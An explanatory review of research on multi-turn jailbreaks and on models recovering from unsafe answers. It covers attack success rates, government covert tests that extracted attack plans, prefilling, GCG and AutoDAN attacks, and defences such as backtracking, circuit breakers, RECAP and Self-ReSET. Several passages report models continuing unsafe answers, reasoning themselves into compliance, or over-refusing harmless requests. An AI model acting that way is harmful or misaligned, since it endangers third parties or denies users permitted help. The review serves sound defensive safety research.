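GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same single-message results, but over several turns attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova models, by contrast, did much better in the conversations than on single messages. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the number of turns is not the only reason the columns differ.

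Turning on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Reasoning may have helped the model detect where a conversation was heading, but the comparison doesn't show whether this caused the drop.

Conley and Chang also sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies, whose success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. A detector that only looks for requests growing steadily more dangerous would therefore miss many successful attacks. Success rates varied far more by model than by strategy. Within every strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 percentage points or more.

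These figures don't predict how often attacks succeed in everyday use. The team included prompts known to be effective and tested the models without the filters that companies add to their products. Each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success was probably higher than the rates in the table. Some of the companies have released newer models since. Cisco says the findings inform its security product, which gives it a commercial interest in the conclusion that models need outside protection.

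In July, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report on Cisco's research. According to the article, the researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversations. The article's range of success rates, 8% to 88%, matches the results in *Proprietary Problems* for harmful requests of all kinds, so 88% is not a reliable success rate for biological weapons. If five turns are enough, a conversation-level classifier has at most four earlier exchanges in which to spot the escalation.

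*Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes covert tests of the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok services in the spring. Two of the services produced plans for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. The information was not new, but GAO says the services assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months.

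GAO ran one scenario per service, so the tests show that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens. Professional investigators may also be more persistent than most users.

Safeguards on all four services refused, removed information or suspended accounts, depending on the case, and the investigators got around them with common techniques. Each service had therefore detected at least part of the attack but did not stop the investigators from getting a plan. Twelve hours is also long enough for many separate conversations, and a safeguard that resets with each new chat would not take an attacker's earlier attempts into account.

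## What happens in a conversation after the first unsafe answer?

A user who has just received an unsafe answer may ask for more detail, try another harmful subject or stop. If the model keeps complying, much of the harm could come after the first failure, so a safeguard that acts only at the next turn would still be worth having. It would prevent less harm if the model usually goes back to refusing. Researchers have only recently begun to measure which is more common.

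### Why a failure may persist

An unsafe answer stays in the context, where it can influence everything the model writes afterwards. The clearest evidence that models follow their own mistakes comes from an arithmetic task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The length of the conversation can't explain this, because only the correctness of the earlier answers changed. The largest models were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they too did worse after a faulty one.

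Models also tend to repeat the particular mistake they have seen. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on difficult multiple-choice questions after putting wrong answers into the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers.

A model can recognize an error and still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models faulty draft solutions to number puzzles and examined only the cases where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still solved far fewer puzzles than it did without a draft. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft.

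Reasoning before answering may protect a model from its earlier mistakes. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models that reasoned first stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the history also helped models that didn't reason, so a system that has detected a failure could try that.

Arithmetic errors are only a rough proxy for unsafe answers, because no one is pressing the model to make another. Two experiments more directly related to safety suggest that how much a model's earlier behaviour persists depends heavily on the model and on how the context presents that behaviour.

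*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 scenarios in which someone has already taken three harmful actions. In one, a student has joined a chat offering leaked exam material, paid for it and used it to plan his studying. Each model then chose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. Under neutral instructions, six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, never chose an unsafe action. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 76% of scenarios, although reordering the options cut this to 47%. A history of harmful actions therefore doesn't force a model to continue them. However, under a different system prompt, four of the six models that had always chosen safely picked an unsafe action in more than 90% of scenarios.

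Harmful text in a conversation may affect a model's next answer less when the next question is about something else. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers, such as reckless financial advice, and then asked about unrelated subjects. When the prompt presented the eight answers as a log of an assistant's replies, a judge model rated 3.9% of the new answers as misaligned. When the prompt also asked for more in the same manner, the figure rose to 52.3%. The presentation of the harmful text made no difference to several other models. If this carries over to ordinary conversations, a request to simplify step four of an unsafe answer is more dangerous than a new harmful request, because it asks the model to continue the unsafe answer.

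In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models assigned a character to play refused more unsafe requests as the dialogues went on, so a long conversation doesn't necessarily erode safety. Safety declined steeply in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, where a hostile user put the model under constant pressure. The turns, the user's messages and the model's own unsafe answers accumulated together, so that experiment can't show which of them caused the decline.

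### Follow-up questions after a jailbreak

In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), Yang, Xiao and colleagues measured how often a jailbroken model goes on to answer further questions. They used four automated jailbreak methods with 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, on 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet. They then asked a second question in the same conversation without a new jailbreak.

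In one version, the second question was an unrelated harmful request. Each of the 320 conversations continued with ten such requests in turn, whether or not the first attack had worked, which made 3,200 second questions for each model and method. Averaged over the models, 20% to 29% of these questions received a harmful answer, depending on the jailbreak method. Rates for individual models ranged from about 1% to 72%.

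The second question succeeded even after the first attack had failed, in roughly 10% of cases on average, so the first unsafe answer can't be responsible for every unsafe answer to the second question. The text of the attack was still in the context and may have helped the second question succeed, or the model may have been willing to answer that question anyway. Yang and colleagues did not ask the same questions in fresh conversations, so the benchmark can't show how much difference the first unsafe answer made.

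The other version asked related questions, but only where the first attack had succeeded. The team sorted the 320 requests by style and wrote eleven general follow-ups for each style, such as a request for more detail on a step. On average, 53% to 65% of these follow-ups produced a harmful answer. (The paper's discussion gives a range of 30% to 40%, which doesn't match its averages.) Claude 3 Sonnet complied with 10% to 18%, while Mistral 7B, an open model, complied with 93% under one method. The harmful answers scored about 4 on a five-point harm scale, so they usually contained more than hints.

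Related questions succeeded much more often than unrelated ones, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the related questions came only after successful attacks and a different judge scored them.

The team also extended some conversations to five turns with two Llama 2 models. The models gave harmful answers to only 3% to 4% of second questions, but once they had done so, they answered later questions harmfully 67% to 80% of the time. Those few conversations were probably the ones in which the models were already most compliant. All the models in the benchmark date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

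### Plotting a safety trajectory

While Yang and colleagues counted how often models kept failing, Sorokoletova and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome looked for the moments when a model stopped failing. They asked 48 master's students to spend a two-hour session attacking Minerva-7B, a small language model trained on Italian and English text. The students could use any kind of jailbreak and wrote mostly in Italian.

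The session produced 1,364 conversations, and the researchers kept 597. They dropped tasks outside their risk categories, such as extracting the model's hidden instructions. When a student had tried several variations of one attack, the researchers kept only the longest and most refined. The remaining conversations contained 2,454 turns, or about four each.

Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, then labelled every user message and every answer as safe or unsafe. The sequence of labels across a conversation is its safety trajectory. The researchers derive two measures from it:

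- Misalignment length is the number of turns for which the model stays unsafe before it recovers.
- Recovery duration is the number of turns for which it then stays safe, until it fails again or the conversation ends.

The padlock conversation has a misalignment length of two turns (3 and 4). The recovery that follows is absolute, meaning it lasts to the end of the conversation, and has a duration of two turns (5 and 6).

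The paper's main example is a conversation in which a student used a well-known role-playing prompt to get racial insults from the model. The pattern names below follow the key on Sorokoletova and colleagues' project page.

| Turn | User's message | Model's answer | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Unsafe | Broken alignment |
| 1 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Successful attack |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Successful attack |
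| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | Broken alignment |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | Benign exchange |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | Broken alignment |
| 6 | Safe | Safe | Benign exchange |

The first failure lasts four turns, from 0 to 3. The model recovers at turn 4 but fails again at turn 5, so the first recovery is temporary. The recovery at turn 6 counts as absolute, although the conversation ends there and the model might have failed again at turn 7.

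The fourth pattern in the key, resistance, in which the model answers an unsafe message safely, never occurs in this conversation. Both recoveries came when the user sent a message the classifier labelled harmless, so the example gives no evidence that the model had become harder to attack. The researchers point out that the classifier may have mislabelled the messages at turns 0 and 3. If those messages were part of the attack, the model complied until the user stopped attacking.

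The researchers labelled the whole set twice, once with a one-billion-parameter (1B) version of Llama Guard and once with an eight-billion-parameter (8B) version.

| | Llama Guard 1B | Llama Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsafe answer | 202 | 193 |
| Of these, with at least one recovery | 87 (43%) | 66 (34%) |
| With more than one recovery | 19 | 5 |
| Average misalignment length, in turns | 1.63 | 2.14 |
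| Average recovery duration, in turns | 3.69 | 2.34 |
| Agreement with human labels | 77% | 70% |

Taken at face value, the model returned to safety in about two-fifths of the conversations that went wrong, usually after about two turns.

### Did the model recover?

A safe answer to a harmless question is weak evidence that the model would refuse the next harmful one. If the padlock burglar had asked about the weather at turn 5, the model would have answered safely, and that would have counted as a recovery. Sorokoletova and colleagues distinguish recoveries that follow a safe message from those that follow an unsafe one, but they don't report how many of each there were. The 43% therefore combines cases where the model refused with cases where the user changed the subject.

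The same figure could also be too low, because students generally moved on to a new task once they thought an attack had worked. A conversation that ends with its first unsafe answer gives the model no later turn in which to recover, but it is still counted as having no recovery. Under the 1B labeller, conversations with a recovery averaged nearly ten turns, more than twice the average for the whole set, possibly just because longer conversations gave the model more chances to recover.

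The average misalignment length has a related problem, because it covers only failures that ended. Suppose a model fails in ten conversations. In four it recovers after one turn, and in the other six it stays unsafe for the remaining ten turns. Its average misalignment length would be one turn, although most of the failures never ended.

The labels are another weak point. The human labels recorded whether each attack had succeeded overall, while Llama Guard labelled individual answers. To compare them, the researchers treated a conversation as safe only if Llama Guard had marked every answer safe. The 77% agreement therefore doesn't show how often the classifier identified the right turn as the recovery. Most of the agreement also comes from safe conversations, which made up 84% of those where the 1B version and the human labels agreed.

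Changing the labeller also changed the results for particular kinds of harm. For hateful content, the average recovery lasted 5.81 turns with the 1B version and 2.28 with the 8B version. The researchers suggest that the model recovered better from hateful and criminal content than from content about weapons or private information. The weapons category had only six to eight recoveries, so that ranking could easily change with more data.

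Sorokoletova and colleagues call their results preliminary and present the method as their main contribution. The trajectory is a useful way to record a conversation. But the numbers come from one small model, so they can't show how often a current model would recover while a user keeps pushing.

### Recovery under continued pressure

*TAF-MED* comes closer to answering that, because its simulated users keep seeking help with treating themselves through all three turns, whatever the model answers. The models recovered in 495 conversations, about 20% of those with an unsafe second answer, and in all of them the user still wanted dangerous guidance. The recovery rate varied widely among the eight models.

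| Model | Unsafe at turn 2 | Safe again at turn 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 202 | 106 | 52% |
| Grok 4.3 | 129 | 67 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 260 | 85 | 33% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 367 | 67 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 361 | 59 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 329 | 53 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 456 | 42 | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 417 | 16 | 4% |

The three models that failed least often at turn 2 also recovered most often, so without extra help, recovery was rarest in the models that needed it most. Eight models are too few to establish a rule, and special training might change the pattern.

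Models were also more likely to give an unsafe second answer if the first was unsafe (89% of the time) than if it was safe (54%). This gap appeared in all eight models. When the second answer was unsafe, the third was safe in 26% of conversations that had started with a safe answer, but in only 9% of those that had started with an unsafe one.

Part of this difference probably comes from the scenarios. If a model is unusually likely to discuss urinary infections, it will tend to fail at both turns, even if the first answer doesn't affect the second. *TAF-MED* acknowledges that giving every model the same safe first answer would better isolate the effect of the follow-up questions.

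The kind of follow-up question also affected whether the second answer was safe. After a safe first answer, questions about what other people take produced an unsafe second answer 80% of the time, compared with 22% for questions about getting medicine from a pharmacy. A model may therefore seem to recover because the next question was easier to refuse, even though the user's aim never changed.

### What a sound measurement needs

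To test recovery, researchers have to keep sending harmful requests after the first unsafe answer. The simplest design continues every conversation for a fixed number of turns, say ten, so that users who give up early no longer distort the result. The requests should be of similar difficulty and in random order. Researchers can then report the share of all failures that ended within one, two or five turns, and the share that never ended.

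To find out whether the unsafe answer itself causes later failures, researchers also need a comparison. Let H be a conversation that contains an unsafe answer, H′ the same conversation with a refusal in its place, and q the next harmful request. The effect of the unsafe answer is

P(unsafe answer to q, given H) − P(unsafe answer to q, given H′)

If a model answers a request unsafely 60% of the time when the conversation contains an earlier unsafe answer, and 45% of the time in the same conversation without that answer, the earlier failure accounts for 15 percentage points. The request has to make sense in both versions of the conversation. A request to simplify step four, for example, wouldn't work if the model gave no steps in the version without the unsafe answer.

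*DailySafe* (2026) shows that such paired tests are practical with current models. It took 60 everyday conversations, changed one earlier user message in each, and kept the final request the same. In one case, the user wants to park in a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. Claude Opus 5.5 supported the user's plan in 3% of trials when the danger was present and in 73% when it was not. A recovery study would change the model's earlier answer instead of the user's message.

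Human annotators should label every turn in at least a sample of conversations large enough to check the automatic labels, because small error rates add up over a conversation. Suppose a model gives five unsafe answers in a row and a classifier has a 5% chance of mislabeling each one as safe. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false recovery in the last four answers is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

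The automatic judge in *TAF-MED* agreed with two physicians on 94% of individual answers, but it missed some recoveries. In the 400 conversations the physicians checked, they found 46 recoveries after an unsafe second answer. The judge found only 33 of these and reported seven others that the physicians did not accept.

The labels also need to record severity. *TAF-MED* has a middle category, "leaky", for answers that reveal relevant information about medicines without recommending a treatment. After an unsafe second answer, 156 conversations moved into this category at turn 3. Counting them as safe would raise the recovery rate from 20% to 26%. But finer categories are harder to apply. Of the physicians' 94 disagreements, 69 involved a leaky label.

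A severity score for each answer still wouldn't measure what the user has learned over the conversation. The simpler step four in the padlock conversation might score low on its own, but it could be what lets the burglar open the lock. Labellers should also judge what the user can do after each turn that he couldn't do before.

The test should also include harmless requests after the failure. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything after a mistake. In *Persistent Personas?*, the models that refused more unsafe requests over time also refused more harmless ones.

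## Can a model be trained to correct itself partway through an answer?

The models in the experiments so far were not specially trained to recover. A developer can try to add this training, so that a model writing the padlock answer stops before step three. The model has to correct itself starting from an unsafe prefix, which is the unsafe part of an answer or reasoning trace that it has already written.

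### Why refusal training leaves no way back

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that models rarely learn to correct themselves partway through an answer because ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. They called this weakness shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such an opening, almost any model will finish the refusal. A version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

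They also compared the two versions token by token as they read harmful answers. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the probability from the model without safety training, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterward, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the other model would. The researchers confirmed this by prefilling, which means writing the start of a harmful answer themselves and letting the model continue. As they prefilled more tokens, the share of harmful answers from safety-trained models rose from near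 zero to over 50%.

Much of this comes from the training data. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, since nobody would naturally write half a harmful answer and then decline. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely, doesn't supply the missing examples. A model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no practice at recovering from one.

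Qi and colleagues therefore added training examples that begin with harmful text and then turn to a refusal. This made models more robust against several attacks, but later tests showed that the improvement was partial and fragile. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled 500 tokens of harmful text into the answers of a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained this way. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, while the original model almost never refused. After only 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the refusal rate at 100 prefilled tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

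Developers can also extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models. A model trained this way is less likely to continue an unsafe answer, but it still can't take back what it has already written.

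### Backtracking

Zhang, Chi and colleagues added a special reset token to models' vocabulary so that they can correct themselves partway through an answer. When the model writes this token, the surrounding software gives the user only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid the same problems.

The training starts from prompts that each have one safe and one unsafe answer. A safety classifier checks randomly chosen openings of the unsafe answer until it finds one that is already unsafe. This becomes the unsafe prefix. In the first stage, the model learns by minimising

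L = −log P(reset, safe answer | prompt, unsafe prefix) − log P(safe answer | prompt)

The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe start, and the second trains it to answer safely from the beginning. The formula has no term for writing the unsafe prefix, because such a term would train the model to produce it.

The second stage trains the model on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. In some pairs, the better answer consists of an unsafe prefix, a reset and a safe answer, and the worse one is the full unsafe answer. In others, the better answer is safe and has no reset, while the worse one starts safely, resets and turns unsafe. This second kind of pair discourages the model from resetting without a reason.

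The second stage was essential. On 1,033 harmful test prompts, Llama-3-8B used the reset token 0.2% of the time after the first stage and 49.9% of the time after the second. After the second stage, 1.5% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model trained in the same two stages without resets. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the unsafe share fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. Helpfulness scores changed little.

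Only about one answer in twenty was unsafe without backtracking, so a model that resets on half the prompts must often be discarding harmless text. In one published example, it declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again. These unnecessary resets mostly waste time. Users waited about a second longer for the first usable words on the harmful prompts, and the model rarely reset on ordinary ones.

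Zhang, Chi and colleagues discard the text before the reset once the whole answer is complete. Most chat services show text as the model writes it, so the user would already have read that text when the model reset. A service could hold back the latest 100 tokens, but that would help only if the model reset within 100 tokens of the first dangerous words. When text is streamed, how soon the model resets therefore matters as well as how often.

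Backtracking also reduced the success of three existing kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Success without backtracking | Success with backtracking | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling a harmful opening | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| GCG, an automated search for text to add to the request | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| AutoDAN, an automated rewriting of known jailbreaks | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

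Under AutoDAN, the reset rate and the attack success rate add up to 121.5%, so at least 21.5% of the answers must have been unsafe even though the model had reset. The jailbreak was still in the context, so it also influenced the model's second attempt. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention a simple remedy, sending a standard refusal whenever the model resets. On these figures, that would have cut AutoDAN's success rate to at most 15.5%, the share of answers without a reset. But every unnecessary reset would then become a needless refusal.

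### Circuit breakers stop an answer without repairing it

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, work on a model's hidden states, its internal representations of the text. Training pushes the hidden states for harmful conversations away from those of the original model and keeps the hidden states for harmless conversations in place. This stops the model from continuing a harmful answer but doesn't teach it what to write instead, so the answer may become incoherent.

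That is enough if the only aim is to withhold step three, but it is less useful to the novelist, who could still have worked with a vaguer version of the scene.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers on 520 harmful requests. GCG, a search-based attack, succeeded 1.7% of the time, down from 30.2% without the defence. But requests disguised as programming tasks still succeeded 45.2% of the time, and FLRT, a stronger search-based attack, succeeded 81.0% of the time. The defended model also refused 53.7% of a set of harmless requests containing alarming words, compared with 11.9% for the original model.

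The same team proposes a rival method, DeepAlign. The researchers rewrite each harmful request as a similar harmless one, collect the model's answer to it, and train the model to move towards the hidden states of that answer, even after a harmful opening. A request about breaking into a shed might then lead to advice on securing one. The programming disguise never succeeded against DeepAlign, FLRT succeeded 6.0% of the time, and the model refused 10.1% of the harmless requests. The team was comparing its own method with a competing one, but the results suggest that a model can learn to change course without refusing everything that sounds dangerous.

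### When the reasoning itself goes wrong

Reasoning before answering gives a model more opportunity to notice a problem, but also to argue itself into complying. Yong and Bach (2025) call the latter self-jailbreaking and trace it to training on harmless reasoning tasks. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar side effect in models that handle both images and text. Attacks from one benchmark succeeded 19.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% of the time against R1-Onevision, which was built on Qwen2.5-VL with extra training in reasoning.

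In an example from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, a user asks how to fool a breathalyser and presents the question as an intellectual puzzle. A model trained to recover first writes that the request is a bit concerning, then that the user may be a student interested in countermeasures, an excuse the user never gave. It goes on to write that the wording looks like a trick question, and declines. Without that training, the same model solves the puzzle and explains the method.

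The opening of a model's reasoning strongly affects whether its answer is safe. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several models the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about a harmful request and let them continue. A seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's reasoning) answered safely 35.9% of the time on its own, 20.8% when continuing from a less safe model's opening, and 63.6% when continuing from a safer model's.

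### Practising on another model's mistakes

Peng and colleagues based a training method called RECAP on this weakness. During reinforcement learning, about half of the safety prompts come with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning already in place. For harmful prompts, this reasoning comes from a poorly safeguarded model and leads towards compliance, while for harmless prompts it comes from an overcautious model and leads towards a refusal. The model being trained has to continue from the flawed reasoning, and training updates use only the text it writes itself. Its reward depends only on the final answer, so it can earn a high reward only by abandoning the flawed reasoning.

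RECAP outperformed DAPO, the same kind of reinforcement learning without the inserted mistakes, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When unsafe reasoning was inserted at the start, the RECAP model answered safely 98.7% of the time and the DAPO model 79.2%. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the figures were 88.8% and 72.9% with no inserted reasoning, so the skill carried over to ordinary use. The RECAP model also gave helpful answers to 91.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are worded to sound dangerous, compared with 78.0% for the DAPO model.

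Further experiments indicate that the flaws in the inserted reasoning matter. When the researchers inserted safe reasoning, the model ended up less safe than with no inserted reasoning, presumably because it could get the reward by continuing that reasoning. Inserting flawed reasoning into every harmful prompt worked less well than inserting it into half of them, because the model then had too little practice at starting safely by itself.

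### Self-ReSET: practising on the model's own mistakes

The flawed reasoning used in RECAP comes from other models and stays fixed throughout training. The model in training makes different mistakes, which change as it improves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed Self-ReSET, a five-step procedure, to collect those mistakes as they occur.

1. The model reasons about a training prompt and answers it. A stream guard, a classifier that judges text token by token, then labels every token of the reasoning according to whether the text up to that point is safe. The team used Qwen3Guard-Stream. To avoid reacting to a single stray label, the system counts the reasoning as an error only if two tokens in a row are unsafe.
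2. The system cuts the reasoning off at the first unsafe token. The model has not yet committed itself fully at that point, which makes recovery easier to learn.
3. It stores the prompt and the unsafe prefix in a replay buffer, a store of past failures that training can use again. The buffer holds 256 of them and drops the oldest when it is full, so the contents keep up with the model's current weaknesses.
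4. Training draws on the buffer first and uses fresh prompts only when the buffer is empty. The model writes 16 different continuations from each starting point. Continuations of a stored failure never go back into the buffer, which prevents errors from piling up on errors.
5. Each continuation receives a reward of 1 or 0. For a harmful prompt, it earns 1 if the final answer is safe. For a harmless prompt, the answer must be safe and must not be a refusal.

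The system then compares each reward r with the others from the same starting point:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes continuations with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 continuations recover. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each recovery has an A of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training therefore strongly reinforces recoveries when they are rare. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards give no basis for preferring one continuation over another, so the system skips the group.

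The guard takes part only in training. Afterwards the model has to notice unsafe reasoning without it.

The team trained three models on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The first three rows give the percentage of safe answers, and the XSTest row gives the percentage of harmless prompts the model answered.

| Test | Original model | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
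|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, openly harmful requests | 63.3 | 89.0 | 84.7 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| Fortress, attacks written by experts | 48.9 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 77.2 |
| XSTest, harmless requests that sound harmful | 98.8 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 60.0 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 62.3 |

Training reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 44% to about 5%, though the model also refused a few more harmless requests. The researchers scored the results with a classifier that had not supervised the training, so the model can't simply have learned to write answers that its training classifiers rate as safe. More than a fifth of the expert-written attacks still succeeded.

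RECAP did slightly worse than plain DAPO here, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found with their own models. RECAP's code was not yet public, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it from the description. The quality of their rebuild may partly explain the gap between the two methods.

To test recovery directly, the team made each model continue from unsafe reasoning it had produced earlier. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were safe when the model continued from the first 50 tokens of that reasoning and when it continued from all of it.

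| Model | RECAP, 50 tokens | RECAP, complete | Self-ReSET, 50 tokens | Self-ReSET, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 38.9 | 14.5 | 74.8 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 72.4 | 40.7 | 82.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4 | 40.6 | 87.7 | 81.1 |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe recovery as stable at different depths into an unsafe trace. The Qwen3-8B results fit that description, but the distilled Qwen model recovered only about half as often from a complete unsafe trace as from a short prefix. This gap is the clearest sign in their data that correcting early is easier than correcting late.

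The hardest test, run on the two distilled models, used an attack that hides harmful intent in reasoning that looks harmless, so no single sentence marks where the reasoning goes wrong. Neither original model gave any safe answers. Self-ReSET raised the share of safe answers to 23.5% for the Qwen model and 37% for the Llama model, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP. Self-ReSET did best of the methods tested, but the attack still succeeded at least 63% of the time.

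The guard's misses may be part of the reason. The researchers checked it on 2,935 partial reasoning traces, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. They found that 94.2% of its alarms were correct, but it missed 904 unsafe traces, about 35% of all the unsafe ones. A failure the guard misses never enters the buffer, so the model gets no practice at recovering from it, and the guard probably misses subtle failures most often.

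### Steering the first few steps

Ghosal and colleagues' method, SafeThink, doesn't require training the model. An existing safety classifier scores each step of the model's reasoning. If a step scores below a threshold, the system rejects it, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the model rewrite the step. The model therefore makes the correction itself but relies on the classifier to detect the problem.

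The team tested a set of short phrases proposed by GPT-4 on 500 examples and found that the wording mattered. Phrases that mentioned safety brought the reasoning back above the threshold, while "Wait, think again" did not. Without a phrase, even the best of 20 alternative next steps usually stayed below the threshold, whereas two alternatives were enough when a safety phrase was added. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour survives training in reasoning, but that the attack makes the model extremely unlikely to produce it unprompted.

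On one benchmark, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 44.0% to 5.3%. Accuracy on visual mathematics problems stayed at about 63.5%, and answers took 0.1 to 0.6 seconds longer. The 500 examples came from the same four benchmarks used for testing, so the phrase may work less well against unfamiliar attacks.

The team then allowed steering only in the first m steps. In three models, each tested on a different benchmark, attack success dropped steeply and levelled off by the third step. The researchers suggest that the first steps set the plan and later ones carry it out. This agrees with Self-ReSET's better results on short prefixes, and it would let a service concentrate its checks on the early steps, where they use the fewest resources.

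These attacks, however, contain a harmful request from the start, whereas the reasoning in the breathalyser example began cautiously and drifted later. A service that stopped checking after three steps could miss that kind of failure, so the finding is better evidence for intervening early than for ending checks early.

### Can a compromised model judge itself?

At inference time, Backtracking, RECAP and Self-ReSET all leave the decision to reset to the model that has just failed. If a jailbreak has led the model to treat a request as harmless, the same misreading will influence that decision. The model in the padlock example wrote the five steps because it had accepted the crime story, and rereading them with the story still in its context might not change its assessment.

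Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse as an answer goes on, because the information the model needs to correct itself fades. They report that a model's hidden states for harmful and harmless answers become harder to tell apart with every harmful token it writes. They also measured how well the model predicted each token of a harmful answer. From the second token to the eighth, Llama-3-8B-Instruct predicted the text about as well as the version without safety training did.

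*Any-Depth Alignment* confirms part of this and disputes the rest. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless text became more mixed up in the hidden state of the most recent token deeper into an answer. But when they inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn in a conversation and read the hidden state there, the two became easier to separate as the answer grew longer. A simple classifier using the states at the marker was right more than 99.5% of the time. The model still held the information, but it was hard to find in the state used to predict the next word.

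The researchers used this to build a correction method. Every 100 tokens or so, the system makes a temporary copy of the answer, inserts the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user gets the refusal and the answer stops. Otherwise the system deletes the copy and the answer continues. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled harmful tokens. With the inserted marker, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. The method worked less well on models with weak safety training, such as one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some harmful text can also reach the user between checks.

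So a compromised model can still judge usefully if something prompts it to reassess its answer. This may not hold for slow escalation, because the harmful text in these experiments mostly followed a single request. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a long, innocent-looking history can make an unsafe final answer resemble a harmless one in the model's internal representations, and reassessing the answer with the same history might not undo that.

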